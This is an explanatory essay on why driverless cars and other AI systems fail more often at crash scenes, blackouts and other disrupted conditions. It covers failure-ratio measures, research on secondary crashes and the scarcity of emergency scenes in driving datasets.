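# Why AI systems fail more often in places already disrupted by other failures

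## What a disrupted scene is and how to tell whether AI fails more there

Driverless taxis, diagnostic software, chatbots and other AI systems sometimes have to work where something else has already gone wrong, such as at a crash site, during a power cut, after a flood, or while a computer service they depend on is down. If they fail more often there than elsewhere, that matters for safety, because people are least able to cope with another failure at such times. Any such difference is also hard to measure. A crash site is difficult for human drivers too, so a higher failure rate there does not by itself show that anything is wrong with the AI.

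In an invented case, two cars collide at a city junction after dark, one of them hits a pole, and the traffic signal goes out. A police officer directs cars by hand through a lane that normally carries oncoming traffic. A driverless taxi arrives, slows, edges forward, then stops across the only open lane with its hazard lights on, blocking an ambulance behind it.

The collision is the primary failure, the first thing to go wrong. It makes the junction a disrupted scene, which is the place and period in which a primary failure has changed the conditions a system works in. The junction stops being a disrupted scene once the wreck is gone and the signal works. The blocked ambulance is a secondary failure, a later failure that would not have happened, or would have been less likely, without the primary one.

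California's legal definition of an emergency is close to that of a disrupted scene, but narrower. *Express Terms* (2026), the California Department of Motor Vehicles' rules for automated vehicles, defines an emergency as a sudden, unexpected occurrence that demands immediate action to protect life, health, property or essential public services. A dark traffic signal on an empty street at four in the morning may not demand immediate action, but it is still a disrupted scene because it changes the driving conditions. Planned road works are not a disrupted scene, because nothing has failed, although the cones and closed lanes can look much the same.

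The taxi may have stopped because its software learned from examples of driving, few of which show a dark signal and an officer sending cars the wrong way down a lane. A difference between the situations in a model's training data and those it meets in use is called a distribution shift. Here even the rules of the road have changed. *When Stopping Fails* (Tandon, Tapia Lopez and colleagues, 2026), a survey of incidents in which automated vehicles stopped badly, points out that officers may overrule signals, halt vehicles in mid-junction or direct them into a nonstandard lane, so the rules temporarily come from a person instead of the traffic code.

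The stop is a fallback, which is whatever a system does when it cannot continue normally. An automated vehicle's fallback usually ends in a minimal risk condition. *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* (2026) quotes the definition from SAE International, an engineering standards body, as a "stable, stopped condition" that reduces the risk of a crash when a trip cannot or should not continue. The form of the stop depends on the fault. *Minimal risk condition*, an entry in the vocabulary of the British standards body BSI, gives two examples. A car on a highway with a minor sensor fault might pull onto the hard shoulder, and a slow urban shuttle with a damaged forward lidar (a laser range sensor) might halt on the spot.

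Another fallback is remote assistance, in which human staff advise an automated vehicle over a network without driving it. At Waymo, Alphabet's driverless-taxi company, a car that cannot resolve a situation sends a request to an operator, who sends back a signal about the safest action, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025). California's rules distinguish this from remote driving, in which a person elsewhere steers and brakes in real time. The quality of the advice is hard to predict in general because standards and qualifications for these operators vary widely between companies, as US senator Markey (2026) reported after investigating the companies. The primary failure can also take out the network that carries the advice, which experts suspected had happened in the San Francisco blackout of December 2025.

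Suppose two more taxis from the same company reach the junction and stop in the same way. That would be a correlated failure, in which several systems fail together more often than they would if their failures were independent.

The invented junction resembles real situations. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that Waymo recalled all 4,488 of its vehicles in November 2026 after some had entered closed freeway lanes and failed to stay stopped for police hand signals.

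### What counts as a failure

A collision counts as a failure. So does a wrong output, such as a misread gesture from an officer or, outside traffic, a wrong diagnosis or a false statement from a chatbot. The taxi in the example is harder to classify because its stop was safe for the vehicle but harmful to others.

That stop put the vehicle in the condition its designers intended, but it does not necessarily count as a success, because the condition is minimal in risk only relative to the alternatives open to the vehicle at that moment. Kröger and Brettin (2026), in *Automated vehicles*, stress that it "does not necessarily result in a safe state". Under the definition that the teleoperation paper adopts, a state is safe only if the system poses no unreasonable risk in it. A car stopped across an ambulance's path can fail that test and still meet the definition of a minimal risk condition.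 California's regulators seem to have taken a similar view. Their older definition referred to a "low-risk operating condition", while the new one uses the SAE wording, which describes a stop and a reduced risk of a crash but does not mention effects on anyone else.

The US road-safety regulator, NHTSA, counts such stops as failures. In July 2026, its *Trump's Transportation Department to AV Developers* listed vehicles that blocked ambulances and fire crews alongside vehicles that drove straight into emergency scenes. The agency's head called the inability to detect and respond to these situations a "functional insufficiency" (Carrier Management, 2026).

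Reporting rules are less settled, and they affect any number that researchers later compute. SAE's *ADS* (2026), a proposal to amend a United Nations regulation, notes that the text requires no report when a vehicle reaches its minimal risk condition in an unsafe place. In April 2026, California began requiring reports of "vehicle immobilization," meaning that a driverless vehicle stops in an active traffic lane, cannot continue, and someone must retrieve it or drive it away. The taxi in the example would count if a police officer had to get in and move it, but not if it sat there for six minutes and then drove off on a remote assistant's advice, even though the ambulance would have lost the same six minutes.

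The definition of failure can even reverse the answer. Suppose a car stops at the edge of every disrupted scene and never hits anything there. If we count only collisions, the car looks safer in disrupted scenes than on an ordinary street, but if we count harmful stops, it fails at a large share of those scenes. Here, all three kinds count as failures, and any figure that leaves one out should be labeled accordingly.

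### The failure ratio

The basic measure is the failure ratio, the probability of failure in disrupted scenes divided by the probability in ordinary conditions:

R = P(failure in a disrupted scene) / P(failure in ordinary conditions)

If a system fails at 1 in 10,000 ordinary junctions and 50 in 10,000 disrupted ones, R is 50. A ratio of 1 would mean disruption does not change the failure rate.

It is usually impossible to prove that a particular failure at a crash site was secondary, meaning that it wouldn't have happened without the disruption. But the ratio R gives the expected share of secondary failures across many cases, which is 1 − 1/R. If R is 50, we would expect 49 of every 50 failures at disrupted scenes to be secondary and one to have happened in ordinary conditions too, while if R is 2, we would expect only half to be secondary.

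This holds only if the ordinary conditions are a fair match for the disrupted ones, and often they will not be, because crashes cluster at difficult places. The California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026) quotes a letter from the county's transport authority about San Francisco's High Injury Network, the 12% of the city's streets that account for more than 68% of severe or fatal injury crashes. According to the letter, the automated-vehicle failures that the public had reported by early 2023 also fell heavily on those streets. A researcher who compared crash sites with the average street would therefore confuse the effect of the crash with the effect of a street that is difficult even without one. The better comparison is the same junction, at the same hour and in similar weather, with and without a primary failure.

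Most public evidence does not supply both halves of the ratio. The regulator's "clear pattern" of interference with first responders is a count of bad encounters, with no count of the times a driverless car passed an emergency scene without trouble. Tandon and colleagues describe their own list of incidents as a small sample from an inconsistent reporting system. Laboratory results tend to give a figure for ordinary conditions but none for disrupted ones. One system in their survey recognised traffic controllers' gestures correctly almost 97% of the time, but under controlled conditions with a standard set of gestures. Tandon and colleagues consider it unclear how well such methods would work in smoke, in bad weather or with a blocked view.

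### Three comparisons

People who argue about whether AI "does worse" in a crisis are often making different comparisons, and evidence for one does not settle another.

An engineer looking for weaknesses will use the failure ratio, which compares how often the AI fails in disrupted scenes with how often it fails in ordinary conditions. A high ratio shows that the AI performs worse in disrupted scenes, but the drop may have little to do with AI.

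A regulator deciding whether to let automated vehicles near crash sites will care more about how the AI compares with people in the same disruption. A small natural experiment of this kind took place on a California freeway on November 6, 2026, when highway patrol officers held traffic behind their cars while they cleared debris. Potter, in *A Waymo Robotaxi Tried To Pass Police Cars. It Didn't Go Well*, recounts that a driverless Waymo edged toward a gap beside the officers until they closed it. The human drivers in the video waited. Hogan, in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, recalls that the first such blockade he met confused him, but he still slowed down and stayed back. The case is suggestive, but it is a weak basis for estimating a failure rate because people don't post footage of robotaxis that wait as they should. This video drew more than 3.3 million views because the car behaved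 strangely.

The remaining comparison is between the world with the AI and the world without it. The AI can change the number of disrupted scenes as well as what happens at each one. Suppose a city has 1,000 crashes a year and passing drivers obstruct the emergency services at 1% of them, or 10 crashes. Automated vehicles then replace the drivers, cut the crashes to 700 a year and obstruct the emergency services at 2% of them, or 14 crashes. The automated vehicles are twice as likely to cause an obstruction at any given crash, but they also prevent 300 crashes a year. Someone has to judge whether preventing those crashes outweighs the four extra obstructions, because a failure ratio can't settle that.

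The part of the problem that is peculiar to AI comes from combining the first two comparisons. People have a failure ratio too. Dividing the AI's ratio by the human one removes whatever makes the scene harder for both:

excess due to AI = R(AI) / R(people)

Suppose again that the AI fails at 1 in 10,000 ordinary junctions and 50 in 10,000 disrupted ones, while people fail at 5 and 50. The AI's ratio is 50 and the human ratio is 10, so the excess is 5. Yet the AI and people fail equally often at disrupted junctions. The AI's ratio is large partly because it fails so rarely at ordinary junctions, only a fifth as often as people do. I would not call that system more dangerous than a person at a crash site, but its maker could not fairly advertise the fivefold advantage as if it applied there.

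### How an average hides the problem

Companies usually publish one overall failure rate, and a large failure ratio barely shows in it. Let q be the share of situations that are disrupted. The overall rate is then the ordinary rate multiplied by

1 + q(R − 1)

If 0.1% of situations are disrupted and failure is 50 times as likely there (R = 50), the overall failure rate is 1 + 0.001 × 49, or 1.049, times the rate in undisrupted situations, an increase of only about 5%. R would have to be about 1,000 for disrupted scenes to double the overall rate.

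The overall failure rate can even fall while the rate in disrupted scenes rises. Suppose a software update cuts failures in ordinary conditions by 10% but doubles them in disrupted scenes. With the same figures as before, the overall rate falls by about 5%, and the company can truthfully report an improvement.

Random testing has the same weakness. Suppose a tester samples 100,000 situations, about 100 of them disrupted, and the system fails in one in 10,000 ordinary situations and one in 200 disrupted ones. The tester should expect about ten failures in the ordinary situations and an average of 0.5 in the disrupted ones, with a roughly 60% chance of seeing no disrupted failures. More driving helps only slowly. Waymo drove 61.5 million miles in California between 2023 and the third quarter of 2025, according to the California State Assembly paper. If 0.1% of those miles were disrupted, that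 would be 61,500 miles, spread over every kind of crash, flood and outage.

The 5% is also an average over time, and disruption is uneven. If a storm or blackout puts 30% of a fleet's situations in disrupted scenes one evening, the same formula gives a failure rate nearly 16 times the ordinary one.

### Four candidate causes

Four things could push an AI system's failure ratio above 1. Conditions may be harder for everyone, because the road is dark, wreckage blocks the lanes and other people behave unpredictably. The model may have to act on scenes unlike those in its training data. The system may have lost support it normally relies on, such as a network connection, a working signal or a remote assistant with time to answer. And many systems may share a design, so that whatever makes one fail makes the others fail in the same place at the same time.

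Dividing by the human ratio removes most of the effect of the first cause. It removes only some of the effect of the third, because people also lose traffic lights and telephones, but a driver who loses a phone signal can still drive. The effect of unfamiliar inputs mostly remains in the excess, because a person who has never seen an officer direct traffic can usually work out what a raised hand means.

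Shared design, by contrast, can do great harm without changing the ratio. If ten taxis near a crash each have a 10% chance of stalling, on average one will stall, whether they fail independently or all together. But the chance that all ten stall is one in ten billion if they fail independently, and one in ten if they share a flaw that stops either all of them or none.

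## How one crash raises the chance of another

Working out how much of a failure ratio is due to AI requires a comparable ratio for people, and some of the best evidence on people comes from roads. Traffic engineers have studied secondary crashes since the 1990s, almost always with human drivers. A secondary crash happens at the scene of an earlier traffic incident or in the queue it caused, in either direction. The earlier incident may be a crash, a breakdown or a burning car.

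Official definitions of a secondary crash differ on whether the first event must also be a crash. *Secondary Crash Research* (Pecheux, Carrick and Pecheux, 2023), a federal study of crash records from ten US states, quotes a Federal Highway Administration definition that requires an "original crash". Under the national guidelines for police crash reports, any "prior traffic incident" is enough.

### From the first crash to the second

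Most secondary crashes start with a queue. A crash reduces a road's capacity by more than the share of lanes it blocks, because drivers also slow down to look. According to the National Academies' *Development of Guidelines for Quantifying Benefits of Traffic Incident Management Strategies* (2022), blocking one of three lanes cuts a busy freeway's capacity by 45% to 50%, and blocking two cuts it by 75% to 80%.

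Suppose a three-lane freeway can carry 6,000 vehicles an hour, and 4,500 an hour are arriving at 60 mph. A crash blocks one lane and halves the capacity to 3,000. Each hour 1,500 more vehicles arrive than get past, so the queue gains 25 vehicles a minute. Its tail moves back up the road as a shock wave, a moving boundary between fast, widely spaced traffic and slow, dense traffic. The speed of the boundary is the difference in flow divided by the difference in density:

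speed of the tail = (flow in queue − flow arriving) / (density in queue − density arriving)

Density is flow divided by speed. The arriving traffic, at 4,500 vehicles per hour and 60 mph, has a density of 75 vehicles per mile. If the queue crawls at 10 mph with a flow of 3,000 vehicles per hour, its density is 300 vehicles per mile. The speed of the queue's tail is the difference in flow divided by the difference in density, or −1,500/225, which means the tail moves backward at nearly 7 mph. After half an hour it is more than three miles from the wreck, out of sight of any flashing lights, and every arriving driver has to brake from 60 mph to 10 mph where traffic was flowing freely a few minutes earlier.

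Mekker, Remias and colleagues used speeds reported by passing vehicles to trace one case in *Characterizing Interstate Crash Rates Based on Traffic Congestion Using Probe Vehicle Data*. A trailer jack-knifed on a slick Indiana freeway at about 8:30 on a February morning in 2015, and the back of the queue moved upstream at about 1 mph for almost an hour and a half. The queue had nearly dissolved when, at 10:16, a passenger vehicle hit a trailer at the back of it, about two miles upstream of the first crash. The new queue lasted more than two hours and grew to nearly ten miles.

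A larger drop in speed seems to make a crash more likely. In *Impact of Traffic States on Freeway Collision Frequency*, Yeo, Jang and Skabardonis (2010) compared speeds at the two ends of short freeway sections near San Francisco and found that the crash rate rose with the difference between them. They suspect that the rate rises more than proportionally, because stopping distance grows with the square of speed. Crashes are probably also more likely when the slowdown surprises drivers. The U.S. Department of Transportation (2025) reports that crashes fell by 56% after roadside signs in Minneapolis began to warn of queues ahead, although the state's transport department cautioned that the estimate may be too high.

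Drivers close to a crash may also be distracted by it. Pecheux and colleagues describe a minor collision beside a Florida freeway ramp in June 2022. For about 50 minutes, traffic passed the two damaged vehicles without trouble. Then a police officer arrived with emergency lights on, and within five minutes a van driver doing about 15 mph ran into the car ahead, apparently while looking at the scene. The timing could be a coincidence, but the case fits the worry that lights meant to protect a crash scene also draw drivers' eyes off the road.

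The same researchers read 275 Florida Highway Patrol reports of crashes that officers had marked as secondary, and sorted those with a clear primary event into six types. In more than three-quarters of these, a driver hit another vehicle in the slowing traffic or a vehicle from the first crash. Other drivers ran over debris, swerved into a barrier or sideswiped someone while changing lanes. "Move over" laws, which require drivers to slow down or leave the lane next to a stationary emergency vehicle, can contribute to these sideswipes. In the remaining type, a driver hit a responder or response vehicle. The sample is too small and local to show how often that happens nationally.

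### Why the estimates disagree

US traffic agencies have long used a rule of thumb that about 20% of incidents are secondary. The National Academies traced the figure to the Federal Highway Administration but could not find its original source. They judged it too high and suggested a range, such as 10% to 15%. Other estimates run from well under 1% to about 15%, and much of that spread comes from differences in how researchers decide which crashes are secondary.

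The simplest way to identify secondary crashes is to use police reports. In the ten-state study, officers marked 51,856 of about 5.5 million crashes as secondary, or 0.94%. The share ranged from 0.10% in Maine and Utah to 3.23% in Illinois, a difference that probably reflects how officers fill in forms more than how people drive. Pecheux and colleagues then looked for an earlier crash on the same route within two hours and two kilometers of each marked crash. They could verify only 15,488, or 0.28% of all crashes.

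The 0.28% figure is better read as a minimum than as an estimate of the true share. The records held only crashes, so the check rejected most crashes that followed a breakdown. It also could not find secondary crashes that officers had failed to mark, which can happen when an officer at the end of a three-mile queue doesn't know what started it.

Automatic methods don't rely on the officer. *Methodological evolution and frontiers of identifying, modeling and preventing secondary crashes* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2018) divides them into static and dynamic methods. A static method counts a crash as secondary if it happens within a fixed distance and time of an earlier incident. These limits are largely arbitrary. Some researchers have used one mile and 15 minutes, while others have used two miles and two hours, a window 16 times as large.

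Wide windows also count crashes that are close together only by chance. Motagi, Namilae and colleagues (2023), in *Point-process modeling of secondary crashes*, studied a short stretch of freeway in Orlando, Florida, that had 583 crashes in three years, or about 0.53 a day. If those crashes were independent and equally likely at any hour, about 4% would still fall within two hours of the previous one. Crashes cluster at rush hour, which raises that figure. Nouri (2022), in *Examining Methods for Identifying the Occurrence of Secondary Crashes*, compared fixed windows with the written accounts in Michigan police reports and found that the windows consistently overestimated the number of secondary crashes.

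Dynamic methods try to follow the actual queue, often with a speed map. The researcher divides the road into segments and the day into short intervals, then marks each combination of segment and interval in which traffic ran much slower than usual for that place and hour. A later crash counts as secondary if the marked combinations connect it to an earlier incident. Using the normal speed for that hour as the baseline keeps ordinary rush-hour queues from counting as disruption.

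*Probability of Secondary Crash Occurrence on Freeways* (Goodall, 2017) applied this method to the 2,466 crashes of 2014 on a 75-mile freeway corridor in Virginia. A cell was slow if its speed was 30% below the historical average. Goodall also counted a crash as secondary if it happened within half a mile of an incident still in progress, even if there was no queue. He found that 9.2% of crashes were secondary to another crash, and 13.8% were secondary to an incident of any kind, including crashes.

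He then applied different rules to the same data. Under the strictest rules, slow cells had to fill the whole line back to the start of an earlier crash, and crashes near the scene had to fall within a fixed time limit. The share dropped to 4.2%, less than a third of the earlier figure.

Studies also use different denominators, which makes their figures hard to compare. Salum, Reyes and Alluri (2024), in *Investigating Factors that Influence the Location and Time Intervals between Primary Incidents*, found 3,906 secondary crashes on one Florida freeway, or 1.5% of 261,153 incidents of all kinds. Goodall's figure is nine times as high partly because it is a share of crashes only. His 340 secondary crashes are 3.9% of all 8,772 incidents on the road he studied.

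### How the risk grows while the road stays blocked

Goodall also fitted a formula for the probability that an incident leads to a secondary crash:

P = e^Y / (1 + e^Y)

With congestion: Y = −2.836 + 0.006985t + 0.000162d

Without congestion: Y = −4.459 + 0.006985t + 0.000162d

Here t is the duration of the incident in minutes and d is the number of vehicles that have reached it or its queue. If an incident causes congestion and lasts 60 minutes, and 2,000 vehicles reach it or its queue, then Y = −2.836 + 0.419 + 0.324 = −2.093, e^Y is 0.123, and P is 0.123/1.123, or about 11%. Without congestion, P is about 2.4%. If responders clear the congested incident in 30 minutes, after 1,000 vehicles have arrived, P is about 7.8%.

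Halving the duration therefore lowers the risk by about three percentage points in this example, or one point for every nine or ten minutes cut. Goodall gives responders a steeper rule of thumb, in which every two to three minutes at a busy scene adds a point. His formula produces that rate only in heavier traffic. At 6,000 vehicles an hour, for example, the risk doesn't rise by a point every three minutes until about the end of the first hour.

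The formula describes a correlation, and part of it may reflect reverse causation, because a second crash can delay the clearing of the first. Serious crashes also take longer to clear and scatter more wreckage, so duration may partly reflect severity. Still, it is plausible that longer clearance times raise the chance of a second crash, and *The integrated analysis of primary and secondary incident characteristics* (Oh, Wood and Dong-O'Brien, 2023) found the same pattern in Iowa. It also reports about three times as many deaths per secondary incident as per incident overall. I would not rely on that comparison, because it is based on six deaths in secondary incidents and the overall figure includes stalled cars and slow traffic.

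Newer research tries to predict secondary crashes as they develop. Han, Abdel-Aty and colleagues (2026), in *Real-time Secondary Crash Likelihood Prediction Excluding Post Primary Crash Features*, trained machine-learning models on Florida freeway data that included 21,236 crashes, 513 of them secondary. They used only traffic, weather and road layout, leaving out the severity and duration of the first crash, which traffic managers rarely know in time.

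Conditions just before the first crash were a poor guide to whether another would follow. At a false-alarm rate of 20%, a model that used them identified only 36% of the crashes that would lead to another, compared with 20% for random guessing. A combined system that also used conditions along the road behind the first crash identified 91% of secondary crashes at the same false-alarm rate. Low speeds and strongly fluctuating speeds were among the best warning signs, which fits the account of queues and sudden braking.

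Even so, most alarms would be false. About 23 in every 1,000 crashes in the data led to another. If the same rates held in daily use, the system would catch 21 of those 23 and raise about 195 false alarms. That many false alarms may be acceptable for switching on a warning sign, but the system's alerts would be a weak basis for closing a road.

### Crashes as aftershocks

Seismologists face a similar problem when they separate aftershocks from unrelated earthquakes, and some traffic researchers have borrowed their solution. In a self-exciting model, also called a Hawkes process, every event temporarily raises the rate of further events. Motagi and colleagues write the expected rate of crashes at time t as

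λ(t) = μ + A Σ α e^(−α(t − tᵢ))

The background rate μ covers crashes that no earlier crash triggered. The sum runs over all earlier crashes, at times tᵢ. Each one raises the rate by Aα when it happens, and this increase then fades at a speed set by α. The average delay before a triggered crash is 1/α.

The branching ratio, usually written n, is the average number of further crashes that one crash directly triggers. It equals the crash's contribution summed over all later time. The integral of α e^(−αs) from zero to infinity is 1, so this total is A.

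The triggered crashes can trigger others in turn. If there are B background crashes, they directly cause nB more, those cause n²B, and so on:

total = B(1 + n + n² + …) = B / (1 − n)

This holds only if n is below 1; otherwise the sum grows without limit. The closer n gets to 1, the more a small increase in n raises the total. At n = 0.1 the total is 1.11 times the background, at 0.5 it is double, and at 0.9 it is ten times.

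For the Orlando data, assuming a constant background rate, Motagi and colleagues estimate μ at 0.392 crashes a day and A at 0.262. That rate means about 430 background crashes over 1,096 days, so the formula gives a total of 430/(1 − 0.262), or about 582. The records contain 583. Fitting the model to the data almost forces the two totals to agree, so the close match shows that the algebra works but is not evidence that crashes trigger one another.

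The formula also implies that triggered crashes make up a share n of the total, which would be 26% in Orlando. Much of that share is probably due to rush hour, because a model with a constant background rate counts some of the extra crashes at busy times as triggered. When the researchers let the background rate vary over the week, the model fitted better in all six cities they studied, and Orlando's A fell to 0.225. They then labeled a crash as secondary only if it came soon enough after another crash. By that rule, 15.09% of crashes were secondary in Orlando and as little as 3.38% in nearby Kissimmee.

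Kalair, Connaughton and Alaimo Di Loro (2020), in *A non-parametric Hawkes process model of primary and secondary accidents*, did more to separate the effect of busy times from triggering. They studied incidents in one direction of London's M25 ring road over about a year, allowing the background rate to vary by hour, day of the week and place, and to follow a long-term trend. They assumed that an incident could trigger others only upstream and that its influence faded with time and distance. They attributed 6% to 7% of incidents to triggering, typically within about 100 minutes and one kilometer. This estimate excludes crashes on the opposite side of the road, which made up about a third of Goodall's secondary crashes.

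Neither model fully separates shared causes from triggering. A sudden patch of ice can cause two crashes ten minutes apart that have no effect on each other, but a model whose background rate depends only on time of day, date and location will tend to count the second as triggered by the first. The branching ratios may therefore be somewhat too high.

These estimates are in any case well below 1. Goodall, whose counts do not depend on a self-exciting model, found that 340 secondary crashes led to only 21 further ones, or about 0.06 each. Long chains of crashes are therefore rare among human drivers.

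### From a share of crashes to a failure ratio

None of these percentages is a failure ratio. To say that 10% of crashes are secondary is to say where crashes happen, without saying how much driving happens there. If s is the share of crashes that fall in certain conditions and q is the share of travel in those conditions, then

relative crash rate = (s / q) / ((1 − s) / (1 − q))

If 10% of crashes happen in conditions that account for 2% of travel, the crash rate in those conditions is (0.10/0.02)/(0.90/0.98), or about 5.4, times the rate elsewhere. If the same conditions accounted for 10% of travel, the two rates would be equal.

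Two groups have measured crash rates in congestion generally, whatever its cause. Mekker and colleagues found that 22.8% of crashes on Indiana's interstates in 2014 happened in congestion, which made up only 1.2% of the mile-hours (one mile-hour is one mile of road for one hour). The crash rate in congestion was 24 times the rate in free-flowing traffic. Yeo and colleagues found that the rate on a Californian freeway was only about 5 times the free-flow rate, both inside congestion and at the back of a queue.

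The difference in units explains much of the gap. Yeo and colleagues counted crashes per vehicle-mile, while the Indiana figure is in crashes per mile-hour, which ignores how many vehicles are on the road. An almost empty mile at three in the morning counts as much as a packed one at five in the afternoon. Congestion happens when many people are driving, and that alone raises the number of crashes per mile-hour. The Indiana figure is useful for deciding where to station tow trucks, but the Californian figure is better for comparing drivers because it is closer to the risk one driver faces over a given distance.

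A ratio of about 5 is therefore a reasonable first guess at the human baseline for collisions in a queue. It could be too low for disrupted scenes, because both studies include the daily rush-hour queues that regular drivers expect. Nouri cites an older estimate that risk increases more than sixfold after an earlier crash.

If human drivers crash five times as often in queues as they do over the same amount of driving in free-flowing traffic, four out of five of their crashes in queues are in excess of the free-flowing rate. An automated car whose collision rate also rose fivefold in queues would show no additional increase due to AI.

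This baseline covers only collisions. Crash records do not show how often human drivers block an ambulance or misread an officer's signal, so many of the failures that regulators worry about with automated vehicles at crash scenes have no comparable human figure. Collision counts also need careful interpretation, because an automated car that brakes smoothly at the end of a queue can still be hit from behind by a driver looking at the wreck.

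## Whether disrupted scenes are missing from training data

A common explanation for AI failures at crash scenes is that the model saw too few such scenes in training. Tandon and colleagues, for instance, write that driving data represent rare scenarios poorly. That could mean that disrupted scenes make up a small share of the data, a smaller share of the data than of real driving, or too small a share given the harm that happens in them. One of these claims can be true when another is false. For example, a dataset that matched real driving exactly would still contain few disrupted scenes, and it might still be a poor choice of training data.

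### What the datasets contain

Most published counts are of emergency vehicles, so they are only a rough guide to the number of emergency scenes (disrupted scenes where police, firefighters or medics are at work).

*nuScenes* (2019) introduced a public dataset of camera and lidar recordings from Boston and Singapore, with labels for 23 kinds of object. A summary of those labels, *data card nuScenes*, lists 49 for ambulances, 638 for police vehicles and 493,322 for cars. Even these figures overstate the variety, because an object gets a new label in every labeled frame it appears in. In *Generalized Few-Shot 3D Object Detection of LiDAR Point Cloud for Autonomous Driving*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2023) counted distinct objects instead and found 2 ambulances, 26 police vehicles and 34 police officers, compared with 27,701 cars.

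One of the two ambulances in nuScenes is in the training split, and the other is in the evaluation split. A model trained only on nuScenes would have to learn what an ambulance looks like from one vehicle, and researchers could test it on only one other. The evaluation split also has just two police vehicles and three police officers, so a good overall score is almost no evidence that a model handles emergency scenes well.

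None of these numbers counts accident scenes. Some of the 26 police vehicles may just have been parked with their lights off.

BDD100K, another public dataset, is much larger. Robohub's *BDD100K* describes 100,000 videos of about 40 seconds each, or about 1,100 hours in total. *BDD100K* (2020) describes image tags for weather, type of scene and time of day. But the ten object labels listed in *The Impact of Different Backbone Architecture on Autonomous Vehicle Dataset* (2023) do not include emergency vehicles. The dataset may well contain dozens of crash scenes, but there is no way to count them from the labels.

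*WOD-E2E* (Xu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes how the robotaxi company Waymo searched 6,391,012 miles of its driving logs for rare and difficult situations. Automatic rules picked out 6,888 miles, or about 0.1%. Human reviewers kept about 30% of those, leaving roughly 2,000 miles, or 0.03% of the original logs. Waymo used the same method to build a public dataset of 4,021 short clips.

The 0.03% is the share that remained after the search, and Waymo did not use it as a cut-off for rarity. It also covers far more than disrupted scenes. The search targeted emergency vehicles blocking a road after an accident, flooded roads and uniformed people directing traffic, but also animals, groups of cyclists and awkward turns. Junctions, debris and pedestrians account for the largest groups of clips, and Xu and colleagues give no separate count of emergency scenes. Disrupted scenes could still make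 up more than 0.03% of the data, because reviewers could have discarded a crash scene that had an easy way past.

Disrupted scenes are therefore almost certainly rare in driving data that wasn't selected to include them, although none of these datasets shows exactly how rare.

### Rare in a dataset, routine for a fleet

NHTSA told developers in July 2026 that emergency scenes are not "edge cases", which seems to contradict those counts. Both can be right, because a company's fleet drives many more miles than most datasets cover.

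Suppose a car encounters one emergency scene every 5,000 miles. A dataset with 20,000 miles of driving would contain about four. If an officer overrides the traffic signal at one scene in ten, there is a 67% chance that the dataset has no example of an officer doing so. A fleet that drives 450,000 miles a day would encounter 90 emergency scenes daily, including nine where an officer overrides the signal. A person who drives 10,000 miles a year would encounter two emergency scenes a year.

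The fleet in this example is realistic, since Waymo drives more than 4 million miles a week, or about 570,000 a day. The rate of one scene per 5,000 miles is invented. The closest thing to a real figure is in Live in the Future's *Waymo Handles 50,000 Emergency Vehicle Encounters a Week*, which attributes the number to a company spokesperson and says it covers only California. Assuming that half of Waymo's miles are in California, the site calculates one encounter every 40 miles. That is a weak basis for an estimate, and an encounter could be just a fire engine passing in the other direction. If the car had to find its way through the scene in one encounter out of 125, the rate would be one such scene per 5,000 miles.

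A larger fleet can also make rare examples practical to collect. Liu and colleagues estimate that recording as many police vehicles as nuScenes has cars might take 15,000 hours of driving, which they consider too expensive. If its cars average 20 mph, Waymo's fleet drives nearly twice that many hours every day.

### How scenes drop out of the data

Several things could make disrupted scenes even rarer in the data than on the road. The evidence for them is uneven.

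Companies sometimes stop driving when conditions are at their worst. Tandon and colleagues list a 2024 case in which several automated vehicles pulled over during severe weather in Austin, Texas, some of them partly blocking traffic. A car that pulls over records the storm only from where it stopped, so its log contains no example of how to drive through one. Regulators can also limit what data companies collect. Wilkins (2026) reports in *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* that California barred Waymo from the state's freeways after its robotaxis entered closed lanes. While the ban lasts, the company can't collect driverless data from the kind of road where its cars had trouble. It could still send cars there with human drivers, and the clips that Xu and colleagues published include some manual driving.

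Recordings can also be lost when a crash destroys a camera or a power cut takes down the network that carries data to the company. The network problem is probably smaller, because a car that stores its logs on board can upload them later. Companies may also withhold footage of injured or dead people, for good reasons. There is no published count of either lost or withheld recordings, so neither is strong evidence that disrupted scenes are missing from training data.

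The best documented problem is missing labels, which leave a scene in the dataset without the information that makes it useful. According to Liu and colleagues, the standard object-detection task on nuScenes ignores ambulances and police vehicles and merges police officers with other pedestrians. *The Impact of Different Backbone Architecture on Autonomous Vehicle Dataset* similarly counts emergency vehicles as cars in nuImages, a related set of still images.

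Labeling police officers only as pedestrians does little harm to collision avoidance, since a car should not hit any pedestrian. But those labels don't train a model to tell an officer halting traffic from a person hailing a taxi. Lidar alone would not help much because, as Liu and colleagues point out, it records shape without color or texture, which makes officers, construction workers and other adults hard to tell apart. Dataset builders can fix the labeling problem, and some have. *Mixed Signals* (2025) describes a newer dataset with a class for emergency vehicles.

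A dataset can also contain many disrupted scenes and still miss most kinds. Suppose scenes vary by light (three kinds), weather (four), traffic signal state (three), who is directing traffic (four), lane layout (five) and type of incident (five), which makes 3,600 combinations. The four scenes in the 20,000-mile dataset can cover at most four of them. The fleet would meet about 33,000 scenes a year, an average of nine per combination, but some combinations would be rarer than others. One that occurs in 1 of every 100,000 scenes would have only a 28% chance of appearing that year.

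This arithmetic overstates the problem, because a good model doesn't need to see every combination. If it has learned about rain and about dark signals, it may cope with a dark signal in the rain. It is more likely to go wrong when one part of a scene changes the meaning of another. For example, a model may have learned separately that a green light means go and that an officer's raised hand means stop, but it also needs to know that the officer takes priority.

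### How scenes get back in

Models that learn from the web may have the opposite bias, because people are more likely to film a burning truck than an uneventful afternoon. In Google's collection of short sound clips taken from videos, *Emergency vehicle* lists 5,730 clips with that label, or 15.8 hours. That is slightly more than the 15 hours of all kinds of driving used for nuScenes. It does not prove that emergencies are more common on the web than in daily life, because there is no matching figure for how often people hear sirens.

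Even if the web has plenty of disaster footage, most of it is shot by bystanders who start filming after the crash and point their phones at the wreck. A driver needs to recognize the same scene from 200 yards away, when only a few brake lights and a flashing blue light may be visible. A model can learn from web data what a fire hose is, but it probably learns less about which lane to choose when one lies across the road.

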